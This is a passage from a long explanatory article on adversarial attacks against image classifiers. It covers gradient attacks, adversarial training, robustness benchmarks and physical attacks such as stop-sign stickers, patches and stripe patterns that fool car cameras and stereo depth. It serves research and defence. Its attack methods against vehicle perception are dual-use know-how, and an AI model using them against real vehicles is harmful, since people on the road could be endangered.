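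The method also worked on simpler classifiers. One, which told handwritten 3s from 7s using a single weight per pixel and no hidden layers, had an error rate of 1.6 per cent. A step of ε = 0.25 raised that to 99 per cent. People can still read digits altered this much because the originals are almost purely black and white. The straight-line assumption is exactly true for a classifier this simple, so FGSM finds the most damaging change the budget allows.

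### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason as the simple classifier. A linear classifier computes a score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the products, written w·x. If an attacker adds a change η to the picture, the score becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Setting η = ε · sign(w) makes every product in w·η positive. For an image with n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by ε × m × n. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels.

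Suppose, for illustration, that a typical ImageNet classifier with 150,528 inputs has weights that all have a size of 0.01, and that each input changes by 0.007. Each change then moves a label's score by 0.01 × 0.007 = 0.00007. If all the changes push the score up, it rises by 150,528 × 0.00007, or about 10.5. After softmax, that rise multiplies the label's probability relative to its rivals by more than 36,000.

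Suppose the attacker picks the sign of each change by tossing a coin. About half the changes push the score up and half push it down, so they nearly cancel. What remains typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs. That square root is about 388, so the score moves by about 388 × 0.00007, or roughly 0.03. The calculated change is just as hard for a person to see as the random one, but it has nearly 400 times the effect.

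This arithmetic is the same whether the weights respond to fur, the position of a panda's ears relative to its eyes, or the bamboo behind it. If a score adds up many small contributions, an attacker can push them all in the same direction. On the linear account, then, a classifier that used the arrangement of parts or the context of the scene could still be easy to fool.

The account has some experimental support. When Goodfellow and colleagues gradually increased ε for one digit, the network's scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong label stayed the same over a wide range of ε. They also tested a radial basis function network, whose scores fall as inputs become less like familiar examples. It mislabelled 55.4 per cent of the altered digits, but its average confidence when wrong was only 1.2 per cent. Under a comparable attack, a more linear network's average confidence when wrong was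 97.6 per cent.

But the linear explanation is incomplete. It assumes that weights keep their size as the number of inputs grows. If the average weight shrank in proportion, the total effect would not grow. A deep network is also not a single linear function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from a picture to its FGSM version and counted how many linear pieces of the network it crossed. The line crossed many pieces, generally more than lines in random directions did. The paper concludes that this contradicts the linear explanation. That may be too strong, since neighbouring pieces could have similar slopes, but the result does show that the network is not exactly linear along the line. Other theories of why such images exist start from the training data or from geometry.

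### Repeating the step

If the error does not follow a straight line, an attacker can take many smaller steps, as in gradient ascent, while staying within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, called *projected gradient descent* (PGD), the standard test of a classifier. It works as follows:

1. Start from the photograph, or from a random point within the budget.
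2. Calculate the gradient for the current picture and move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the error.
3. Trim any value that is now more than ε from the original or outside the permitted range.
4. Go back to step 2.

In symbols, xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))), where L is the error and Π is the trimming. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. Four upward steps take it to 108, and trimming cancels any further rise. If the gradient then changes sign, the value can come back down. FGSM would have moved it to 108 or 92 in a single step.

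Repeating the attack step makes a large difference. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) attacked an ordinary ResNet-18 that labelled 94.98 per cent of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. With a budget of 0.06, or about 15/255, FGSM lowered its accuracy to 18.72 per cent. PGD, which repeats the step, lowered it to zero with the same budget.

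The attack above is untargeted because it only makes the correct label less likely, and "gibbon" happened to become the most likely label instead. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and changes the pixels in the direction that lowers the error.

An untargeted attack can make the correct label less likely without making another label win. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example of two altered versions of one picture. In the first, the correct label had a 30 per cent share and its closest rival had 20, so the attack failed. In the second, the correct label had 35 per cent but one rival had 57, so the attack succeeded. PGD would rate the first version higher because the correct label's share is lower. Their attack instead targets the gap between the correct label and its strongest rival.

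Mądry and colleagues still had reason to think PGD was a strong test. They ran it on several pictures, using 100,000 random starting points for each. The runs for each picture ended at very different altered versions, but the network's error was nearly the same on all of them. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find perturbations that caused much more error.

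### Why perturbations transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples fill broad regions, and that a perturbation works as long as it points roughly the right way. Szegedy and colleagues had thought of adversarial examples as small pockets that random sampling would rarely hit, but they also observed that examples made for one network can fool another. That would be surprising if the pockets were small, because two networks would need to have them in the same places.

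Extending the earlier illustration shows how rough the match can be. Suppose a second network also has 150,528 weights of size 0.01, and their signs match the first network's at 55 per cent of the inputs. A perturbation calculated for the first network then pushes the second network's score in the intended direction at 55 per cent of the inputs and in the opposite direction at the other 45 per cent. The net effect is about 1.05, which is a tenth of the 10.5 from a direct attack but nearly 40 times the effect of random noise.

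Networks trained on similar pictures may well learn similar weights, which would also explain why they often make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits on a deep network and tested them on a simple linear classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. A radial basis function network agreed with the deep network only 54.3 per cent of the time when both were wrong. The researchers noted that linearity does not explain every shared mistake.

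Shared weaknesses also limit the value of combining networks. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the outputs of 12 digit-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Perturbations designed to fool just one of the 12 still caused an error rate of 87.9 per cent in the whole group, compared with 91.1 per cent for perturbations designed to fool all of them.

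### Training on the attacks

In an early version of adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to a network's error on ordinary digits and on FGSM versions of them, which they recalculated as the network changed. The error rate on FGSM digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on digits with random noise barely helped, leaving that rate at 86.2 per cent for one kind of noise and 90.4 per cent for another. The linear account predicts this, because random changes mostly cancel out and rarely fall in the direction where the network is weak.

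Defending against one-step attacks does not necessarily protect against stronger ones. Mądry and colleagues found that, for large budgets, networks trained on FGSM images learned to handle those particular images and had no resistance to PGD. They described the goal of training with this formula:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted changes, such as all those within ε. In the inner part, "max", the attacker looks for the change δ that makes the error on picture x as large as possible. E is the average over pictures x and their correct labels y. In the outer part, "min", the developer looks for weights that keep the average of these worst-case errors small. In practice, the program runs PGD on a batch of training pictures, adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered pictures, and then runs PGD against the adjusted network on the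 next batch.

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps, produced a network that labelled 45.8 per cent of test pictures correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. Attacks transferred from other networks did less damage. Accuracy was 64.2 per cent when the perturbations came from a second, independently trained copy of the robust network, and 86 per cent when they came from an ordinarily trained copy. On handwritten digits, the adversarially trained network kept 89.3 per cent accuracy under the strongest attack tested, even with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

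This protection lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures to 87.3 per cent, compared with 95.2 per cent for the same design with ordinary training. Training also takes roughly eight times as much computation, because there are seven attack steps before every weight update. The network has to be larger too, because its boundaries must go around every permitted version of each picture, not just the original. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every picture the same label.

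*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes *robust overfitting*, in which accuracy on test pictures altered to fool the classifier peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls.

### Measuring robust accuracy

A robust accuracy figure depends on the attack used to measure it. If the attack fails on a picture, there may be no successful perturbation within the budget, or the attack may have missed one. A stronger attack could find the missed perturbations and lower the figure, so the figure is an upper limit on the classifier's true robust accuracy.

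Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two common reasons why PGD misses perturbations. The first is its fixed step size, which may be too large to settle on the best change or too small to reach it. Their version of PGD starts with a step size of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the error, it halves the step size and restarts from the best picture so far.

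The second reason is that the usual measure of error can hide the gradient. The classifier described earlier gave lion, bus and starfish scores of 5, 2 and 1. If a developer multiplies all its scores by 100, every picture keeps its label, but these three scores become 500, 200 and 100. The share for lion is then so close to 100 per cent that a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds the remainder to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow, and the classifier looks harder to fool even though it isn't.

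Croce and Hein's replacement is a ratio:

−(score of the correct label − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 5, 2 and 1, this ratio is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = −0.75. For 500, 200 and 100 it is still −0.75, so multiplying all the scores by the same number no longer hides anything. The ratio becomes positive when a wrong label has the highest score.

Their test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of the improved PGD, one using the ordinary error and the other using the ratio to target nine wrong labels in turn. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that uses no gradients and submits up to 5,000 altered pictures to the classifier. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks.

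Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was more than ten percentage points lower. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. They also accept results from attacks designed for a particular defence, so developers gain less from tuning a defence to AutoAttack alone. The table gives some of their results in per cent. Swin-L is a large vision transformer.

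| Dataset and classifier | Budget | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, highest-ranked | 8/255 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-100, highest-ranked | 8/255 | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, ordinary training | 4/255 | 76.52 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, adversarial training | 4/255 | 64.02 | 34.96 |
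| ImageNet, Swin-L, highest-ranked | 4/255 | 78.62 | 59.68 |

The two ResNet-50 rows in the table compare networks of the same design. The robust one is 12.5 points less accurate on unaltered photographs, and it still fails on almost two thirds of photographs under attack. On CIFAR-10 the difference in accuracy on unaltered images is only about one point, but this may understate the effect of robustness because the highest-ranked network is far larger than the ordinary one.

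Other sources give slightly higher figures for ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a Swin-L with 79.7 per cent accuracy on unaltered photographs and 62.3 per cent under AutoAttack, with a budget of 4/255. RobustBench gives a robust accuracy of 59.56 per cent for what appears to be the same network. The higher figure comes from a sample of 1,000 photographs, compared with 5,000 for RobustBench, and chance alone could easily shift a result from so small a sample by three points. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports robust accuracies between 26 and 64 per cent for ImageNet classifiers, but its highest figure for CIFAR-10 is also 64 per cent, well below the RobustBench leader, so its results are hard to compare with RobustBench's.

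Adversarial training shows that missing information from outside the picture cannot be the whole reason classifiers are fooled. It supplies no captions, second views or facts about pandas. The network is trained on altered versions of the same kind of pictures with the same labels, yet its accuracy under attack can rise from zero to well over half. The training might still work partly by making the network rely more on context within the picture, such as how an object's parts fit together. The higher accuracy does not show whether these networks also see as people do.

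Protection against small changes to each pixel does not carry over reliably to other changes. Croce and colleagues report that an ordinary network correctly labelled 74.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks managed between 22 and 38.8 per cent. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine types of attack in which accuracy under the worst attack was lower than random guessing.

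### Defences that look stronger than they are

Many proposed defences failed once somebody designed an attack for them. An early example is *defensive distillation*, which trains a second network to copy the softened confidence scores of a first. It reportedly cut attackers' success rate from 95 to 0.5 per cent. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016), Carlini and Wagner introduced three attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

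Defences like this often suffer from *gradient masking*, in which the gradient stops being useful to an attacker although harmful perturbations still exist. Multiplying the scores by 100 can cause this. So can adding random noise at every step, which makes the gradient point somewhere different each time, or including an operation such as rounding that blocks useful gradients. For this reason, RobustBench does not normally accept defences that have zero gradients, use randomness or run their own search while classifying. *Auto-ART* notes that even TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that weighs ordinary and worst-case errors separately, can mask gradients under some settings.

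More recently, *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a multi-scale ensemble, a classifier that looks at several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. This was meant to make it hard for an attacker to fool all the scales and layers at once. The classifier did well under AutoAttack. Attacks on it also produced changes that looked to people like the target object, which seemed to show that it had learned more meaningful features.

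Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr re-evaluated the defence later that year and found severe gradient masking, caused by the random noise and by the way the classifier combined its predictions. They got around both with established techniques, such as averaging the gradient over many random runs. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, fell from 62 per cent to less than 15. The human-looking perturbations and the good AutoAttack score had therefore been poor evidence that the randomised classifier was robust.

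Whether a defence works can also depend on when the attacker acts. Earlier studies found that JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, removes some of a perturbation when applied after the attack. Evans and colleagues instead attacked pictures that had already been compressed. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, an FGSM attack on the original pictures left accuracy at 23.4 per cent, while an attack on the compressed pictures left it at 8.5 per cent, with similar visible distortion. An attacker would need access to the compressed picture to do this, so compression may still help in systems that prevent such access.

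The attacks used for ranking are also still improving. Liu and colleagues report that their attack outperforms earlier gradient-based ones, including Croce and Hein's improved PGD. But *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* found that BETA, a separately designed attack, only matched AutoAttack against several adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. This is some evidence that the figures for ordinary adversarial training are not badly inflated.

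### Certified guarantees

A *certified* defence avoids relying on attacks by proving that no change within a budget can alter the label of a given picture. The method that first worked at the scale of ImageNet is *randomised smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The program makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, and outputs the label that the classifier gives most often. A small change to the original picture can shift the vote only slightly, so a large majority is safe. If a share p of the noisy copies gets the winning label, the label is certain to stay the same for any change shorter than

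R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84 per cent, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1, so R is about 0.5. Since the program can test only a finite number of noisy copies, it uses a cautious estimate of p, and the guarantee holds with very high probability.

R limits the overall length of the change, the measure that Szegedy's team used. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, alters each by only 0.0013, a third of one step in an 8-bit image. An attacker who can alter each value by up to 4/255 can make a change about 12 times as long. Cohen and colleagues could certify correct labels for 49 per cent of ImageNet test photographs against changes of length up to 0.5. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that certified defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on datasets such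 as CIFAR-10 when the allowed change was large.

### How far can larger networks go?

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues concluded that robust networks might be achievable and that larger ones would do better. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) tested how much scaling could improve robustness. They trained many networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted formulas relating robust accuracy to network size, the amount of training data and the quality of computer-generated training pictures. From these formulas, they found that earlier record-holding networks had used computing power inefficiently. By balancing these factors better, they produced the network that leads the CIFAR-10 ranking, with a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent.

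The same formulas predict that robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 will rise slowly and then level off near 90 per cent. To see why, the researchers showed people some of the altered pictures that had fooled their best network. They estimated that people's accuracy would also level off near 90 per cent, because some attacks had changed these tiny pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. The test still counts a classifier as wrong on such pictures, so part of the network's shortfall from 100 per cent is due to a flaw in the test. But the leading network is still about 16 points below the 90 per cent limit, and the formulas imply that reaching it by scaling alone would take an impractical amount of computation.

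Progress on this benchmark has since been slow. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the Bartoldson network, released two years earlier, as first on CIFAR-10.

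## Do printed patterns and altered objects fool cameras in the real world?

In a digital attack, the classifier receives every pixel exactly as the attacker set it. An attacker who prints a picture or puts a sticker on an object has much less control. Printers reproduce colours inexactly, and a camera may not register very small differences in colour. The image also changes with distance, angle and light, and the attacker can't choose the background.

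Some perturbations still work after printing if the printed picture is photographed carefully. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers printed pictures altered with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, photographed them almost head-on, and then straightened and cropped the photographs. The resulting images still fooled a classifier.

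In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that such results are weak evidence about self-driving cars, because a moving car sees a sign from many distances and angles. They altered photographs of stop signs, printed them on ordinary paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They ran these photographs through YOLO, an *object detector*, which finds the objects in a picture and draws a labelled box around each. With a repeated gradient attack, 32 per cent of the signs that had fooled YOLO as digital files no longer did so when photographed from 0.5 metres, and 86 per cent no longer did so from 1.5 metres.

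Distance did not always weaken the attack. FGSM produced coarser perturbations against a sign classifier, and these worked better from 1.5 metres than from 0.5. Each perturbation seemed to work best at a particular distance.

The team also drove a car towards large printed signs. YOLO's one notable mistake was to label an altered sign a "sports ball" in two frames of video, and it labelled the sign correctly in every other frame of that approach. The team concluded that a simple majority vote over recent frames would let a car recognise the sign. But nobody had designed these perturbations to work from several distances, and the team left open whether an attacker could make one that worked from most viewpoints.

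### Optimising over many views

Athalye and colleagues showed that an attacker can. Their method, *expectation over transformation*, simulates many views of an altered picture or object and looks for a change that works well on average. In symbols, it looks for the altered version x′ that maximises

E[log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here x is the original, y is the label the attacker wants, and t is a randomly chosen view, with its own angle, distance, lighting and camera noise. P(y | t(x′)) is the probability the classifier gives y in that view, and E is the average over all the views. The distance d measures how different the altered version x′ looks from x, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts against the solution.

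Averaging the logarithm of the desired label's probability favours changes that work in every view. Suppose there are only two views. One change gives the label a probability of 99 per cent in the first view and 1 per cent in the second, so its average logarithm is about −2.3. Another gives the label 50 per cent in both, for an average of about −0.7. The second change scores higher, although it never produces a confident answer.

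The researchers tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a random target label for each. They made 1,000 random variations of each altered photograph by rotating, rescaling, shifting, and lightening or darkening it, and adding noise. On average, an Inception-v3 network gave the target label 96.4 per cent of the time and the correct label 0.9 per cent of the time. When the original photographs were varied in the same ways, the network labelled them correctly 70 per cent of the time.

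For solid objects, the simulation draws the object from a random angle, and the attacker can change only its surface colours. The team 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, then photographed each 100 times while moving around it. The network labelled ordinary prints of both objects correctly.

| Altered object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
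|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle (target: rifle) | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball (target: espresso) | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the other wrong labels were related to the target. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver" and "holster".

The turtle's shell, head and flippers were in their usual places, but the network still misclassified it. Combining more views would not have helped, since a majority vote over all 100 photographs would still have returned "rifle". Extra views protect a classifier against an attacker who planned for only one view, but this attacker had planned for many.

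An attack that must work across a wider range of views usually needs a larger change, and some of the altered objects had visibly odd colouring. The method also gives no guarantee for views outside the simulated range. The attackers had full access to the network and printed only two objects.

### A patch that outweighs the main object

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, applied the same idea to a printed sticker. Their program averaged over different positions, sizes and rotations of the patch, and over different background photographs, so an attacker could place the resulting pattern in a scene without knowing what else was there.

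In the researchers' best-known demonstration, the network VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. When they put a patch on the table beside the banana, leaving the banana in full view, the label changed to "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence.

Softmax helps explain how this can happen. Suppose a classifier has only two labels and gives banana a score of 10 and toaster a score of 5. Banana's share is 99.3 per cent. If the patch raises toaster's score to 15 and leaves banana's at 10, toaster's share becomes 99.3 per cent. A patch can therefore change the classifier's answer without hiding the main object, as long as it adds stronger evidence for something else.

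Brown and colleagues blamed the way researchers set up the task. A photograph may contain several things, but only one label counts as correct, so the network learns to pick the most salient item. They argued that the patch is far more salient to the network than any real object. In support, a picture of a real toaster worked much less well than a patch of the same size. But the survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) reports that the claim that the patch becomes the most salient part of the image did not hold up. The softmax arithmetic does not depend on that claim.

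The team made the patch for the banana demonstration with full access to VGG16 and four other networks. They also tried it on a phone app whose network they had not seen, where it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They expected object detectors to be harder to mislead this way, because a detector labels each object separately. It might report a toaster where the patch was and still find the banana.

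### Altered stop signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) designed black and white stickers that caused a classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. To people, the stickers looked like vandalism. They also tested full-size posters of a stop sign with subtler changes. To make the changes work under varied conditions, they combined simulated views with real photographs of signs taken at different distances and angles.

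The researchers tested two classifiers they had built. LISA-CNN sorted 17 kinds of American sign with 91 per cent accuracy, and GTSRB-CNN, trained mainly on German signs, was 95.7 per cent accurate. In the stationary test, they photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between about 1.5 and 12 metres away. In the driving test, they filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier gave the speed limit the researchers had chosen as the target.

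| Altered stop sign | Classifier | Stationary test | Driving test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle poster | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not tested |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

These results weaken the objection from Lu and colleagues. If the classifier gives the same wrong label in 84.8 per cent of frames, a majority vote over frames will usually be wrong too.

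But the test made the attack easier in other ways. The researchers knew every weight in the classifiers, and they cropped the sign out of each frame by hand. This removed the junction around the sign, and no program had to find the sign first. When the researchers cropped the pictures less precisely, the share labelled with the chosen speed limit fell to 70 per cent for LISA-CNN and 60 per cent for GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still gave some wrong label at least 90 per cent of the time.

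A car needs an object detector to find signs, and researchers disagreed about whether the stickers would fool one. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) found that they did not, using data that Eykholt's team had shared. Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, who had all worked on that paper, reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) that they could now fool detectors with physical objects, though only by making large changes. Eykholt's team also extended its attack to the YOLO detector.

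### Tests on production cars

All of these experiments used networks whose details the attackers could study. Carmakers do not publish theirs, so an attacker has to design the attack on a substitute network and rely on it transferring to the car's. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first success of this kind against a commercial system in real driving conditions. The result came from a single system, so it could not show how common the weakness was.

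Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four production cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference. All four were 2023 or 2024 models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The researchers chose three published attacks that aim to hide a sign from the car and that had previously transferred between networks in physical tests: RP2 (from Eykholt's team), SIB and FTE. They made each attack against two substitute networks and applied it to stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, wherever the car could recognise that type of sign. This gave 30 combinations of car, sign type, attack and network, and they drove past the altered sign three times for each.

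The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. The original papers reported an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer between networks. FTE had the highest rate in those papers, at 89.8 per cent, and had also fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it never worked in these tests.

Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. One was an RP2 attack, although RP2 had transferred only 18.9 per cent of the time in its original test. The car's recognition of stop signs was therefore more vulnerable to this attack than the research networks had been, which shows that a low average success rate can hide a serious weakness in one model of car. No attack fooled the same car's recognition of speed limits.

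Poor copies of the attacks probably do not explain the failures. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because the original code had not been released, but their versions did about as well as the published ones, or better, against the networks originally targeted. Maps cannot explain the failures either, since the researchers had put up the signs temporarily on the roof of a car park.

These tests were limited. The cars moved at only 5 miles per hour for safety, and all the tests took place on sunny afternoons. Three runs per combination are too few to measure an intermittent effect. The researchers judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, so the tests do not show how a car that brakes by itself would have behaved.

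### Remembering a sign once seen

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars behaved as if a sign were still there after it had been hidden. They showed the sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where it had been. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from one video frame to the next, typically keeps a detection for no more than three seconds. These cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position, however long that took.

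This kind of memory gives the car context from earlier moments. It makes a sign harder to hide, because the car keeps a sign in memory after recognising it once, so the attack has to work at every moment when the car could otherwise recognise it. The same memory makes it easier to get the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because the fake has to succeed only once.

Suppose the approach to a sign has m stretches, each long enough for the car to recognise and remember it, and an attack succeeds with probability x in each stretch. The chances of success for the whole approach are then

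hiding a real sign: xᵐ

creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If an attack has an independent 50 per cent chance of working in each of five stretches of a camera's approach, hiding an object succeeds 3.1 per cent of the time, because it must work in every stretch. Faking an object succeeds 96.9 per cent of the time, because it needs to work in only one. Averaged over the approach, both attacks would score 50 per cent.

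The researchers applied a version of these formulas to printed signs they had photographed outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres. When the attacks had full access to the target network, their estimated success at hiding a stop sign fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent for RP2, from 87.1 to 45.1 for SIB and from 47.5 to 5.2 for FTE. When the attacks had to transfer to other networks, the average fell from 39.1 to 12.6 per cent. SIB can also create false signs, and its estimated success in transfer was 64.2 per cent for creating signs and 12.4 for hiding them.

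These estimates may overstate the effect of memory. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the stretches are independent, but the same stickers in the same light may well succeed or fail in all of them. The tests on the cars are consistent with that possibility, since every combination either always worked or never did.

Those tests also don't show that memory stopped the attacks. The one car without this memory resisted all six attacks on it, and the only car that the attacks fooled did remember signs. Wang and colleagues describe memory as one potential major factor in the low success rate, which seems about right, since differences between the cars' networks and the substitutes could also account for much of it. The researchers tested the cars only with attacks that hide signs, so the study doesn't show how easily a false sign would have entered the cars' memories.

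Comparing successive video frames can help in other ways. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) proposes raising an alarm when the objects detected in two frames are inconsistent. It also found that object tracking makes attacks harder, but carefully designed ones still succeed. As with the turtle, information from other moments helps least against an attacker who has planned for it.

### Stripes and misjudged distances

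A car can also recognise an object correctly but misjudge its distance. Many vehicles, drones and robots estimate distance with a *stereo camera*, two cameras mounted side by side. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports research, led by Sara Rampazzi with two Japanese universities, on how black-and-white stripes and other repeated patterns disrupt these estimates.

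An object appears at slightly different positions in the left and right images, and the difference, called the *disparity*, is larger for near objects. If the cameras are a distance B apart and have a focal length of f pixels, an object with a disparity of d pixels is at a distance of

f × B / d

The hard part is finding d. For each point in the left image, the program searches the same row of the right image for the best match. A door handle or a number plate usually has one good match, but a stripe has several because it looks like the stripes next to it. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this as C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns), where C measures how poor the match is at point x, s is the spacing of the pattern in pixels and n is any whole number.

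For example, let f be 1,000 pixels and B be 0.3 metres. An object 10 metres away has a disparity of 30 pixels. If it has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, disparities of 20 and 40 pixels match almost as well, so the program may place the object at 15 or 7.5 metres instead.

In one test, Rampazzi's team projected a pattern like a checkerboard onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system estimated that part of that vehicle was closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, in conventional matching algorithms and in AI models. A striped fence can have the same effect without an attacker.

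This is a failure of depth estimation, and it would remain even if the system labelled every object correctly. It also complicates the idea that more context would solve the problem, because a stereo camera already supplies a second view and the error arises in matching the two views.

Repetition alone does not always fool the system. When *DepthVanish* tested a simple repeated pattern on a small patch 7 metres away, the system estimated 7.1 metres, and the paper went on to look for more effective arrangements. The Florida team reports that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) instead covered a whole object with a texture calculated to make the object's estimated depth blend into the background. In a complete driving system, the texture led to missed obstacles and faulty route planning.

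The Florida researchers also developed defences aimed at the matching step. For conventional algorithms, they changed the software to recognise repeated patterns and stop the program from choosing a wrong match. For AI systems, they changed the models, because Rampazzi wanted to fix the cause rather than add more training examples. They tested the defences in simulation and on a real vehicle at a closed test site.

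### Demonstrations and documented harm

Researchers have demonstrated many other physical attacks. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, survey attacks that use shadows, reflected sunlight, flickering lights, road posters and patterned clothing. In one attack, sunlight from a round mirror made a classifier mistake a 30 km/h sign for an 80 km/h sign. They conclude that a vehicle is most exposed through the input to its sensors, because an attacker may need only a printed pattern or a light, not access to the software.

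Other sensors can help, but they have weaknesses too. Waymo's robotaxis combine 13 cameras with radar and with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, while Tesla's cars rely on cameras without lidar. A system that interprets each sensor's data separately can check the results against each other before combining them. When a system merges the data earlier, an error from one sensor can spread to the shared result. Gupta and Passerone also describe an attack that fools systems with both cameras and lidar by keeping the false lidar data consistent with the camera image.

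It is hard to say how much danger these attacks pose to any particular car. The survey found that studies use different datasets, networks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success, and it calls for a common benchmark that would include collisions and emergency braking. Wang and colleagues' results show that an attack can work well against a research network and have no effect on a production car.

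The attacks in the survey are research demonstrations, and most took place in simulations, laboratories or controlled road tests. The survey also cites two real crashes as evidence that vision systems are not robust enough: a fatal one in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot, and one in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber hit a pedestrian. It does not attribute either crash to an adversarial image.

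## Do classifiers recognise whole objects or only local patterns?

Fooling images that repeat one part many times are only weak evidence of how much classifiers depend on the arrangement of an object's parts, because a search selected the images for high classifier confidence. Other experiments have tested this dependence with ordinary photographs, or with pictures that nobody had tuned against a particular network.

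### A classifier that cannot use arrangement

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier that has no way of using part arrangement. Their *BagNet* is a ResNet-50 in which they shrank most of the three-by-three filters to a single pixel, so that each of its internal results depends on only a small square of the picture. It labels a photograph in four steps:

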